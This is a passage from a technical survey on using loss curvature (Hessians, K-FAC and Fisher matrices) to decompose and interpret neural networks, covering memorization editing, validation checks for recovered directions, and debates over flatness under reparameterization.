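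The first task is hard for a curvature method because five directions in a two-dimensional space cannot all be perpendicular. But all four tasks also suit L3D because few inputs are active at a time, as the method assumes.

The correct division into subnetworks is not known for real networks. Chrisman and colleagues divided one attention layer of an 8-million-parameter story-writing model into 100 subnetworks, with a reconstruction error of 40 percent. Many of the subnetworks responded to recognizable phrases. One was most important after "Once upon", and another after "Thank", where the next word is "you". In one block of a small image classifier, the error was lower, at 23 percent, but the subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40 percent of them were unused.

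#### Gradients of training documents

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) decomposes ordinary loss gradients, one for each of 5,000 documents used to fine-tune Gemma-3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. The fine-tuning changed only 2.2 million added parameters. Rosser expresses each gradient in a K-FAC eigenbasis and divides each entry by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that high-curvature directions do not dominate. Sparse dictionary learning then approximates each gradient as a combination of a few of 500 directions, or "atoms".

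Rosser measures an atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the gradients of its top 20 documents. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1. The highest-scoring atoms corresponded to types of task, such as short factual questions (0.73) and grammar correction (0.67). Moving the weights along an atom for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bullets from 33 to 94 percent, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. That atom's coherence was only 0.10, so coherence is a poor guide to which atoms can change behaviour.

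The atoms captured the kind of task rather than its subject matter. Rosser attributes this to the training data, which consisted of instructions and responses. The projection may also contribute, because it keeps only the top 50 eigenvectors for each of the 136 added weight matrices. Directions that matter for only a few documents have low average curvature, so the projection can remove them before the search for atoms.

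### Deleting directions with low average curvature

If averaging pushes the directions for individual examples to the bottom of the spectrum, deleting the lowest-curvature directions should remove what a model has memorized. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models and image classifiers in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Earlier studies had found that the loss is unusually sharp around memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that this is consistent with their approach because each memorized example is sharp in its own direction, which looks flat on average, while directions shared by many examples keep a moderate curvature.

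Their edit applies to one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model and compute the two K-FAC factors, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its output.
2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of the input factor, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of the gradient factor, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
3. Write W as a sum of rank-one matrices uᵢvⱼᵀ with coefficients uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The estimated curvature along each is λᵢμⱼ.
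4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero.

K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix, so the edit uses only first derivatives of the outputs.

#### Effects on memorized text

The researchers edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose training data are public, and kept 60 percent of the curvature. They then gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. In a second test, the model had to supply the last 8 tokens of famous quotations. They compared the edit with Balanced Subnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove, and with an SVD edit, which deletes the smallest singular values of the weight matrices without using any data.

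| Edit | Training passages recalled | Quotations recalled | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Balanced Subnet did much worse on quotations, which were unlike the passages it had learned from. The K-FAC edit does not need such passages to compute the directions, although the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit. All three edits made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

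An SVD edit, which ignores the loss entirely, removed about as much memorized text from this model as the K-FAC edit, at a slightly lower perplexity. This makes the role of curvature less clear. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 28 percent of quotations survived the edit, compared with 40 percent for SVD. It also did better in an image classifier trained with 10 percent of its labels replaced by random ones. Both edits reduced the share of wrong labels the network reproduced from 82 to 3.5 percent. After the K-FAC edit, the network gave the true label for 66.5 percent of these images, compared with 58.9 percent after SVD, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

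#### Effects on facts, arithmetic and reasoning

The edit affected some abilities of the 7-billion-parameter model far more than others. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106 percent of the original's on tests of logical reasoning, 93 to 99 percent on factual questions that came with a source text, 74 to 86 percent on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics tests with a lot of arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of facts. It dropped by 78 percent relative to the original for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries.

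Activations followed a similar pattern. At the input to one feed-forward layer, memorized passages activated the bottom half of the eigenvectors 23 percent more strongly than other text did, and other text activated the top tenth 26 percent more strongly. Arithmetic problems produced a pattern similar to that of memorized passages.

Merullo and colleagues do not conclude that arithmetic is memorized, because low average curvature could also come from a precise mechanism that few inputs use. They describe their explanation of the differences between tasks as speculation. They also do not claim to have fully removed memorized text, which may return after further training. K-FAC's smallest eigenvalues can also be numerically unreliable.

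#### Whether individual examples explain the flat directions

Low average curvature can come from high curvature on a few examples or slight curvature on all of them, and K-FAC factors cannot distinguish the two. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) examined individual examples' contributions. They computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer in small image classifiers, which is also calculated from first derivatives. They added 500 randomly labeled images of random noise to the CIFAR-10 training set. A network can only memorize the labels of such images.

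Keeping only the top 45 eigenvectors of the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs but cut accuracy on the noise images from 100 to below 30 percent. The same edit in the last layer did not separate the two kinds of image.

For an eigenvector u, let cᵢ = uᵀFᵢu be the curvature of example i along u. The participation ratio (Σcᵢ)²/(nΣcᵢ²) is 1 if all n examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the first layer, this ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Photographs contributed most to the top and noise images to the bottom, as expected from the averaging argument.

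The argument worked less well for wrong labels. When the researchers instead changed 10 percent of the labels on real photographs, correctly and incorrectly labelled examples contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum. Keeping the top eigenvectors still reduced memorization in some layers. But in one later layer, the separation was much clearer when they left the mislabelled images out of the Fisher matrix, which requires knowing which labels are wrong.

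The noise images also shared directions with each other. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the top nine eigenvectors of a single noise image's Fisher matrix, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell to 76 percent. This contradicts the simplest version of the argument, in which every memorized example has directions that no other example shares. Mislabelled photographs fit that version better, since the network still predicted 99.8 percent of the wrong labels after the same operation.

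A linear regression shows when such deletion helps. The researchers give it r informative features and d "barcode" features, random numbers that have nothing to do with the correct answer but help the model fit noisy labels. Deleting the barcode weights after training on n examples reduces the expected squared error on new data by

(variance of the label noise) × d/(n − r − d − 1)

With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is 11 percent of the noise variance. For a linear model with squared error, the curvature is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x. Its eigenvectors therefore separate the two kinds of feature only if the informative ones vary more. In this example, the barcode features have variance 1, and an informative feature with variance below about 1.32 mixes with them. Deleting low-curvature directions then removes useful information too.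 The losses in arithmetic and rare facts may have a similar cause.

#### Writing into flat directions

Two later methods use low-curvature directions to add information instead of removing it. *CrispEdit* (2026) projects the updates that teach a model new facts onto directions of low K-FAC curvature to minimize disruption to its other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) restricts the updates to combinations of low-curvature eigenvectors from both K-FAC factors. If κ is the highest curvature in the allowed space, a weight change ΔW raises the estimated loss on the data to be preserved by at most ½κ‖ΔW‖².

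This limit applies to the average loss. If the results for OLMo-2 carry over, rare facts and arithmetic depend on the same flat directions, so an update could damage them while hardly changing the average loss. Tests of such methods should include rare knowledge as well as general benchmarks.

### Hessians for groups that are known in advance

If one already knows which examples belong together, one can average the curvature separately for each group. Two researchers tried this in 2023 with a small convolutional classifier. Each training image blended a handwritten digit with a random 6 × 6 pattern that had the same label, so either one was enough to classify the image. The network learned both, reaching about 95 percent accuracy on blended images and over 50 percent on digits alone and on patterns alone.

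The researchers then computed the leading eigenvectors of the loss Hessian on digits alone and on patterns alone. This is the full Hessian, so unlike the other methods here it includes second derivatives of the outputs, although the Gauss-Newton term probably dominates where the network fits the data well. To damage one ability and preserve the other, they changed the parameters by

Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v

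Here v is a leading eigenvector for the ability being damaged, the rows of V are the leading eigenvectors for the ability being preserved, and t is the size of the step. The bracket removes the part of v that would affect the preserved ability. In the two-group example from the start of this section, v is proportional to (1,1) and V contains (1,0), so the step is along (0,1), which changes the loss for the second group but not for the first.

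With such steps, the researchers could raise the loss on patterns while largely preserving performance on digits, and vice versa. They concluded that the two abilities occupy nearly independent sets of directions, or modules. However, the network they used in these experiments had additional pretraining and was accurate on digits and patterns separately, which may have made the modules easier to separate.

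The researchers also tried to find modules without knowing the groups, in a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). They moved the parameters steadily further from the trained solution along Hessian eigenvectors. At a distance of 10 units, all the circular patterns in the first layer, each of which belongs to one module, were intact. At 15 units, one broke, which identified its module. They only outlined this search and did not expect it to generalize well to large models.

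### A basis that leaves out redundant directions

Redundant parameters can hide a network's structure, so *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from directions that don't matter, whereas the methods so far search for ones that do. It measures redundancy with a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between a changed network's outputs and the original's. At the original parameters every difference is zero, so the Hessian's output-curvature term vanishes exactly, leaving only the Gauss-Newton term, which is built from first derivatives.

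They identify three sources of flat directions:

- **Dependent activations.** If two units in a layer always have equal activations, one can shift weight from one to the other without changing anything. This gives one flat direction for each unit in the next layer.
- **Dependent gradients.** If the outputs never respond to some combination of a layer's pre-activations, the weights that feed into that combination are free to change, at least to second order.
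- **Synchronized ReLUs.** These are units that are active on exactly the same examples, which turns Kühn and Rosenow's approximate symmetry into an exact one. Four such units give up to 16 flat directions, compared with 4 for units that switch independently.

Their proposed Interaction Basis removes redundancy of the first two kinds. It is a set of directions in a layer's activation space, computed from two matrices, G and M, that are averages over the data. G is the average of ffᵀ, where f is the vector of the layer's activations. M is the average of the sum of ggᵀ over the outputs, where g is the gradient of an output with respect to f.

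1. Change coordinates so that G becomes the identity matrix, and drop the directions in which the activations never vary.
2. Find the eigenvectors of M in these coordinates.
3. Drop those with eigenvalue zero, which do not affect the outputs, and rescale the rest by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with mean squares 4 and 1, and the network's only output is f₁ + 2f₂. In the new coordinates, f₁/2 and f₂, the gradient is (2,2). M therefore has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and the basis consists of a single variable proportional to the output.

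The construction is the same simultaneous diagonalization that recovered hidden directions from two output Hessians. If no two eigenvalues of M are equal, it gives the same variables, up to sign, after any invertible linear change to the layer's coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate it by assuming, as K-FAC does, that activations and gradients vary independently and that layers do not interact. The basis cannot have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it could not separate the five inputs that L3D found in two dimensions. A variant gave sparse and interpretable results on toy models, but Bushnaq and colleagues report that it was much less useful on language models.

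Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest looking for modules by examining how flat directions combine. The loss w₁²w₂² stays at zero if either parameter moves away from (0,0) alone, but rises if both do. The Hessian at (0,0) is zero, so it does not show this conflict. Flat directions in two modules that do not interact cannot conflict in this way. All else being equal, modular networks should therefore have more freedom in their parameters, although they present this argument as heuristic.

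### What counts as a component

| Method | What it decomposes | Component | Evidence from cases with a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF (Matena and Raffel) | A Fisher matrix for each example | Parameter direction, or weights for individual parameters | 30 of 32 components select examples that share a concept from the compiled program |
| L3D (Chrisman and colleagues) | A gradient for each pair of examples | Low-rank parameter direction | One subnetwork for each expected computation in small networks |
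| Gradient Atoms (Rosser) | A loss gradient for each document | Parameter direction | Not tested |
| K-FAC editing (Merullo and colleagues) | The average Fisher matrix of a layer | Rank-one weight matrix | Recall of deliberately wrong labels falls from 82 to 3.5 percent |
| Hessians by group | The loss Hessian for each dataset | Set of parameter directions | Digits and patterns respond to different parameter changes |
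| Interaction Basis (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Average activations and output gradients | Direction in activation space | Recovers the singular vectors of linear networks |

The results in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. L3D has the most direct evidence because its test compares the directions themselves with the known computation, but the test was run only in very small networks. The evidence for NPEFF comes from a much larger transformer, with 23.5 million parameters, and concerns the choice of examples. K-FAC editing has the strongest results on models of practical size, but they show only that a whole band of the spectrum contains memorized material, not that any single component corresponds to one memory.

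The two-group example shows why. Both groups have curvature along the main eigenvector of the average, (1, 0.41), so this eigenvector is useful for ranking directions but doesn't separate the groups. NPEFF and L3D can return the groups' own directions, (1,0) and (1,1), if there are enough components and most examples use only one of them.

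## Testing whether the directions are real

A symmetric matrix always has eigenvectors, and a factorization program always returns factors, so a calculation can produce directions that the network doesn't use. Six checks can catch this, in order: numerical convergence, comparison with random directions and an untrained network, stability across samples and training runs, the range over which the quadratic approximation holds, recovery of a known structure, and intervention on held-out data. The early checks take little computation, and failing one usually makes the later ones pointless.

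### Numerical convergence

For a unit vector v and an estimated eigenvalue λ, one Hessian-vector product gives the residual ‖Hv − λv‖. The residual is zero for an exact eigenvector, and some true eigenvalue always lies within that distance of λ. If the residual is large, or if v changes direction with more Lanczos steps or a different random starting vector, the solver has not converged and v may mix several eigenvectors. With finite differences, it also helps to vary the step size, because a solver can converge to the eigenvectors of an inaccurate matrix.

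A small residual confirms the eigenvalue, but not always the eigenvector. Let A have rows (5.01, 0) and (0, 4.99), and let B have rows (5, 0.01) and (0.01, 5). No entry differs by more than 0.01, about 0.2 percent of either eigenvalue, and both matrices have eigenvalues 5.01 and 4.99. But the eigenvectors of A are (1,0) and (0,1), while those of B are (1,1) and (1,−1), a rotation of 45 degrees. If the two eigenvalues were equal, every direction in the plane would be an eigenvector, and which ones the solver returned would be arbitrary.

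The plane is much more stable than the vectors in it. Suppose both matrices also have a third dimension with eigenvalue 1. The first two eigenvectors then span the same plane in both. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far such a subspace can turn. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states a version that goes back to *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014):

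sin Θ ≤ 2‖E‖/gap

Here Θ is the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces, ‖E‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the error matrix in magnitude, and the gap is the difference between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. In the example, ‖E‖ is about 0.014. For the first eigenvector alone, the gap is 0.02 and the bound on sin Θ is 1.4, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. For the plane, the gap is 3.99 and the bound is 0.007, which limits the angle to less than half a degree. It is therefore better to compare whole subspaces that end at a clear gap in the eigenvalues. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) shows that a smaller gap is enough if the error is not strongly correlated with the matrix. Sampling noise may meet this condition, but systematic error is less likely to.

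If the columns of V and W are orthonormal bases for two subspaces, the singular values of VᵀW are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. They all equal 1 when the subspaces coincide. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) uses these cosines to compare the top ten directions of the loss Hessian with those of the average of ggᵀ over gradients g. All ten cosines were close to 1.

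### Random directions and an untrained network

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a p-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of k/p, which is tiny for most networks. Almost any real structure gives a higher value than this baseline, so a fair comparison also has to include known structure.

The leading directions of two independently trained networks could overlap just because their layers have similar mean inputs. Wu and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors often have roughly the form u ⊗ x̄, where x̄ is the layer's mean input. Suppose a layer has 200 inputs and 200 outputs, and its nine leading directions overlap by 0.02 between the two networks. Random nine-dimensional subspaces of the layer's 40,000 weights would overlap by much less, 9/40,000 or about 0.0002. But two networks with the same x̄ and unrelated vectors u would overlap by 9/200, or 0.045, so partly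 similar mean inputs could account for the whole 0.02.

In tests of behaviour, the control is a random direction of the same length as v. If the random direction has as much effect as v, the effect comes from the size of the step or the method of measurement.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one that has the same architecture and data shows which structure was learned. If the untrained network has the same directions or the same low rank, these come from the architecture and the inputs. For example, logit gradients cluster even before training, and Singh and colleagues trace part of the Hessian's rank deficiency to the network's layered structure, which is present from initialization.

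### New samples and new training runs

The next step is to keep the weights fixed, compute the subspace on two separate sets of examples, and measure the principal angles between the two subspaces. Directions that differ greatly between the two sets reflect the choice of examples. The remedy is to use more data or a smaller subspace.

Disagreement between training runs is harder to interpret because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. To compare directions in parameter or activation space, one has to either match up the units first or compare what the directions do, such as which examples they affect most. Input space doesn't have this problem because pixel 100 is the same pixel in every run, so a direction there that changes completely from run to run is probably an accident of training.

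### How far the quadratic approximation holds

Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight a, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by a weight b. It should return 1 for the input 1. As long as a is positive, the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. At a = b = 1 the fit is perfect, and the Hessian is a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s. Its eigenvalues are 2 along (1,1) and 0 along (1,−1).

If both weights change by t, the Hessian predicts a loss of 2t². The true loss is (2t + t²)²/2.

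| Change in each weight | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| −0.1 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The prediction is off by about 10 percent for a step of 0.1 and is useless for a step of 1. The flat direction is also flat only for small steps. Raising a by t and lowering b by t gives a loss of t⁴/2, which reaches 0.5 at t = 1.

A researcher should plot this comparison in both directions along v and report the distance at which the error passes a chosen limit. If that distance is much shorter than the steps of interest, such as a steering vector, the eigenvector may be correct but fail to predict the effects of those steps. Saturation can cause the same failure by making an interaction undetectable in the local Hessian.

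#### Manipulating explanations through curvature

A gradient explanation scores each pixel by the derivative of the winning class's output, so it relies on an even simpler, linear approximation. A small step δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For example, z = x + 50y² has gradient (1, 0) at (0, 0), so only x seems to matter. At (0, 0.01) the gradient is (1, 1), although z has risen by only 0.005. Lowering x by 0.005 brings z back to exactly 0 and leaves the gradient at (1, 1).

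Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed the explanations of real image classifiers while barely changing their outputs. They adjusted the pixels of one image to bring its explanation close to that of a second image, with a penalty for changing the outputs. This requires second derivatives, so they replaced ReLU with SoftPlus during the search and tested the finished images on the original network. Changes that were hard to see could give a picture of a dog the explanation of a cat. Across six explanation methods, each tested on 100 images, the predicted class never changed and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

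They also proved a limit on such changes when the explanation is the gradient scaled to length 1. Between two nearby points with the same output, the explanation changes by at most the distance between them along the surface of constant output, multiplied by that surface's largest curvature. The surface's curvature in a given direction is the Hessian's curvature in that direction divided by the length of the gradient, so explanations are easiest to manipulate where the output bends sharply and its gradient is small.

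For SoftPlus networks, the limit is proportional to β, and SoftPlus approaches ReLU as β grows. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the explanation on a copy of the network with β near 1 and leave the classifier unchanged. This recovered the original explanations and made new attacks harder, though strictly speaking these explanations describe the smoothed copy.

The input Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, but the attacks still worked on these networks because the gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions. A zero Hessian at one point is therefore no evidence that an explanation is stable. Curvature directions should also be tested by recomputing them at nearby inputs with nearly the same outputs.

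### Recovery of a known structure

The fifth check is to plant a structure in a model or matrix of realistic size and run the whole analysis on it. The score should compare the recovered directions with the planted ones, because the wrong directions can still give a close reconstruction when the data don't uniquely determine the directions. A second run with nothing planted shows how often the method finds structure that isn't there.

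One can find a method's detection limit by weakening the planted structure until the method fails. Suppose one adds c uuᵀ, where u is a unit vector, to a symmetric d × d matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation σ. By a standard result of random matrix theory, for large d the top eigenvector is essentially unrelated to u unless c exceeds σ√d. With d = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, the limit is a planted curvature of c = 1. At c = 2, the squared cosine between u and the top eigenvector is 0.75.

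If the method misses a planted structure as strong as the one it finds in the real network, both its positive and negative results are weak evidence. Recovering the planted structure supports the method's results only in similar cases. For example, a method that recovers perpendicular directions may still fail when the directions are crowded together.

### Intervention on held-out data

The last check is to change the network or its activations along a direction and measure the effect on examples that weren't used to find the direction or choose the step. If the effect disappears on these new examples, the direction fit only the original sample. If the effect is no larger than for matched random directions, the network doesn't depend on that direction in particular.

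In the networks tested so far, learning happened mostly outside the class-related directions, even though most of the gradient lay along them. Gur-Ari (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon moves into the span of the Hessian's top eigenvectors, and suggested that learning may happen there. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this idea on two small image classifiers and a transformer for text. They trained each network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, until more than 95 percent of the gradient's length lay in the top subspace. From then on, the loss stopped falling if they kept only the part of each step inside that subspace, but fell about as fast as with full steps if they removed that part.

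Song and colleagues illustrate their explanation with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x, but x contributes only 0.05 of the 0.175 loss. Random batches keep pushing x away from zero, so steps along x mostly undo that noise, and lasting progress comes from slow movement along y. In the real networks, the alignment disappeared as soon as they switched to gradients computed on all the training data.

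Whether a step lowers the loss also depends on its size. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, prove that if a quadratic loss is much more curved in some directions than in others, then for a range of step sizes, steps inside the top subspace raise the expected loss while steps outside it lower it. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) repeated the intervention with a Hessian computed on examples set aside before training. Steps inside the top subspace again failed to reduce the loss, but training only outside it from the start was often unstable at larger learning rates.

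Learning can still work within a low-dimensional subspace found another way. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) differentiates the final weights with respect to the initial ones. Training worked well when restricted to about 300 of the directions in which it shrinks small differences between starting points, but it needed around 4,000 of the directions that it leaves almost unchanged.

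### Rescaling the weights

A direction can pass all six checks and still depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the network with loss (ab − 1)²/2, start at a = b = 1, then multiply a by 10 and divide b by 10. The function is unchanged, because ReLU preserves positive factors, but the Hessian now has rows (0.01, 1) and (1, 100). Its top eigenvalue rises from 2 to 100.01, and the eigenvector changes from (1, 1), which weights a and b equally, to (1, 100), which is almost entirely along b.

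*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this rescaling to challenge the idea that networks at flat minima of the loss do better on new data. Multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α turns the Hessian H into DHD, where D is diagonal with entries 1/α for the first layer's weights and α for the second's. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can therefore be rescaled to make the top eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing how well the network does on new data.

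In deeper networks, rescaling can change even the number of large eigenvalues. If the Hessian at a minimum has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can make at least r − n eigenvalues arbitrarily large. For the linear network with 410,880 parameters discussed earlier, r is 30,720 at a perfect fit and n is 1,280, so this applies to at least 29,440 eigenvalues.

*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient as well. In the example, the gradient of ab goes from (1,1) to (0.1,10). Dinh and colleagues make the same point about rescaling inputs. If preprocessing divides a pixel's value by 10, the first derivative with respect to the new value is 10 times as large, and the second derivative is 100 times as large.

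#### Invariant measures

One reply is to measure something that rescaling cannot change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvature along a is b², so this product is a²b², which equals 1 at both points. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that rescaling whole layers or single units does not change a related measure.

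*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats equivalent networks as a single point. Here the product u = ab identifies that point, and the loss (u − 1)²/2 has curvature 1 in u. But curvature in this reduced space still depends on a definition of length, because substituting u = v³ changes the second derivative at the same minimum from 1 to 9.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, use an explicit matrix G to define length. At a minimum of the loss, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian, stay the same under a change of coordinates, provided that G changes along with H. For example, if the weights a = b = 1 are rescaled to a′ = 10a and b′ = b/10, G changes from the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 100. The top eigenvalue of G⁻¹H is still 2, and its eigenvector (100,1)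 is the old direction (1,1) in the new units.

*On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) similarly objects that Dinh and colleagues compared different parameterizations in one arbitrary reference space. Both replies deal with new coordinates for the same network, but neither settles how to compare two equivalent networks in the same coordinates, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work.

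*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix to define length. This is a poor choice for finding special directions with G⁻¹H, because at a perfect fit with squared error the Fisher matrix is proportional to the Hessian, so every direction that affects the outputs gets the same eigenvalue. Kristiadi and colleagues add that the Fisher matrix is singular when a network has more parameters than it needs, so G⁻¹ does not exist.

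A flatness measure also has to be invariant under the right symmetries. According to *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026), adding the same vector to every class's output weights leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make a common proxy for flatness arbitrarily large. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) argues that invariance is necessary but not sufficient, because invariant measures differ in how well they capture the spectrum.

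#### A justified scale

The alternative is to keep the ordinary Hessian and justify its scale. Weight decay provides one justification, since a² + b² is smallest at a = b = 1 among all positive weights with ab = 1. For inputs, one can measure each direction in units of how much the data vary along it. One can test the result by rescaling the network without changing its function and repeating the analysis. If the order of the directions changes, the finding holds only for the chosen scale.

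### Rank and discarded information

Because D is invertible, rescaling cannot change the rank of the Hessian, so rank may seem safer to interpret than eigenvalue size. Hebbar (2022) argued in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, an AI Alignment Forum post, that at a minimum of the loss, the Hessian has the same rank as the Jacobian of the outputs on all training examples. Hebbar attributed low rank mainly to discarded information. If two inputs produce the same activations in some layer, their gradients with respect to all later weights are identical, so the full gradients are more likely to be linearly dependent.

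In the comments, Spencer Becker-Kahn questioned both claims. The loss Hessian is JᵀH_ℓJ plus the output-curvature term, and its rank can differ from that of J in two ways:

- **The output-curvature term may remain.** As Hebbar noted in reply, a minimum requires only that Jᵀ times the loss gradient with respect to the outputs is zero, and that gradient itself may not be. With z = θ², a target of −1 and squared error, the minimum is at θ = 0. J is zero there, but the second derivative of ½(θ² + 1)² is 2.
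- **H_ℓ may remove a direction.** A parameter that adds the same amount to every logit gives J rank one, but softmax cross-entropy doesn't change, so the Hessian is zero.

The ranks agree for squared error at a perfect fit, because the errors are zero and H_ℓ has only positive eigenvalues. A diagonal H_ℓ would not be enough to guarantee this, contrary to Hebbar's suggestion, because some of its diagonal entries could be zero.

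Even then, low rank does not necessarily mean that the network has discarded information. For positive inputs, the network with weights a and b computes abx. Its gradients are (b,a) at x = 1 and (2b,2a) at x = 2, so the Jacobian has rank one instead of two. Yet one can recover x exactly from the output. The flat direction exists because one can rescale the weights without changing ab. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes part of the loss surface's degeneracy to the choice of parameters rather than to the function. Becker-Kahn also warned of circularity, since one can define "information loss" so that it means little more than a low-rank Jacobian.

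*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, a follow-up post by CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), interprets the Hessian's eigenvectors at a perfect fit as independent features. For f = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, the features are the parameter derivatives 1, x and cos x, and the Hessian's entries are proportional to the sums of their products over the training data. Becker-Kahn objected that this example is unusually simple because f is linear in its parameters, and that the derivation assumes a single output. With several outputs, H_ℓ also affects how the features combine.

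For the function abx, the derivatives with respect to a and b are bx and ax, which are the same feature at two scales. There is one independent feature both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1, but its size, measured by a² + b², rises from 2 to 100.01. The post uses both the number of features and their size to explain how broad a minimum is, and Dinh and colleagues' objection applies only to the size.
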